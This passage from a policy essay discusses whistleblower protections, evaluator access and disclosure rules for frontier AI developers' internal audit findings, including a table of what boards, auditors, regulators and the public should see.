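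OpenAI has since set such rules for its embedded evaluators. Apollo Research may talk to employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people. The list helps because employees on it now know they may talk. But a human reviewer who isn't on it couldn't discuss the backlog with Apollo without the company knowing first.

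### Whom the law protects

Whistleblower laws would only partly help that reviewer. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An internal auditor of safeguards would probably qualify, but a salesperson who noticed the same problem might not. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a supervisor.

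SB 53 protects employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company who can investigate or fix the problem. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, as Illinois law does. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators as protected recipients, so an employee who took a concern to one, such as METR, would have less protection than one who took it to the attorney general.

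The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who report within the company or to the authorities, and in some cases those who go public, for instance if the authorities have not acted or the danger is imminent. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees nationwide, including those who report serious dangers that break no law.

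Lawmakers could close the gap by adding the external auditor or licensed verifier to the list of protected recipients. This would be less risky for developers than protecting conversations with anyone at all, because the auditor already has a duty of confidentiality. The FRONTIER Act would also let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the government, but a three-week backlog that hadn't yet led to harm would probably not count as one.

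### Four readers with different needs

The argument about candour is strongest against publishing everything and weakest against showing findings to an external auditor who must keep them confidential. The table lists suggestions for what each reader should see.

| | What the reader has to decide | What it should see | What it can usually do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Board** | Whether to make managers act | Full findings, causes, responsible managers and overdue repairs | Raw logs |
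| **External auditor** | What to test and how far to rely on internal audit | Full reports, test records, the audit plan and any changes to its scope | Customers' identities; most details of model design |
| **Regulator** | Whether the company broke the law and whether its own checks work | Serious findings and their repairs; full reports if there is a reason | Minor findings and early drafts |
| **Public** | Whether to trust the company's promises | Material breaches, how long they lasted and whether the company fixed them | Employees' names; details that would help an attacker |

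Changes in the scope of internal audits matter as much to the external auditor as the findings. A list of findings from Wells Fargo's internal auditors would not have shown that they had dropped sales practices from their planned audit of branches.

A regulator could start by requiring something like FDA's old certificate, in which the company confirms that it did the audits and made the repairs. The regulator could ask for the reports if the certificate was false or a serious incident occurred. The auditors would know that the regulator might read their work, but they wouldn't be writing every sentence for a prosecutor. They could also keep the test results, which others can check, separate from their opinions about who was to blame.

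The public has to rely on others to examine some of the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to see that material and publish their evidence and conclusions. This works only if the company can't use redactions to change the impression readers get.

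The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact a report to protect trade secrets, security and their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A broad reading of that last term could cover nearly everything an auditor found about the monitoring system. A narrower rule would let the developer redact which phrases the monitoring misses, but not the fact that the reviews were three weeks late. Developers would have to justify each redaction, and an official with the unredacted copy could at least challenge an excessive one.

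Evaluators can also tell readers how much the redactions matter. In its 2026 pilot with four developers, METR wrote a private report for each company and asked which non-public details it could use. It then stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But a company could silently withdraw from the pilot before approving any of those details, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly support and didn't need for its main assessment. An external auditor with a legal duty to report could be less accommodating.

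Timing can resolve some of the remaining conflict. If internal audit finds that the new coding tool runs without monitoring, publishing the gap at once would tell attackers which product to use. The board and the external auditor should know immediately, and the public can wait until the engineers have connected the tool to the monitoring system. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods" of this kind. Such a period needs a fixed end date, because otherwise a developer could keep a finding secret by never fixing the problem.
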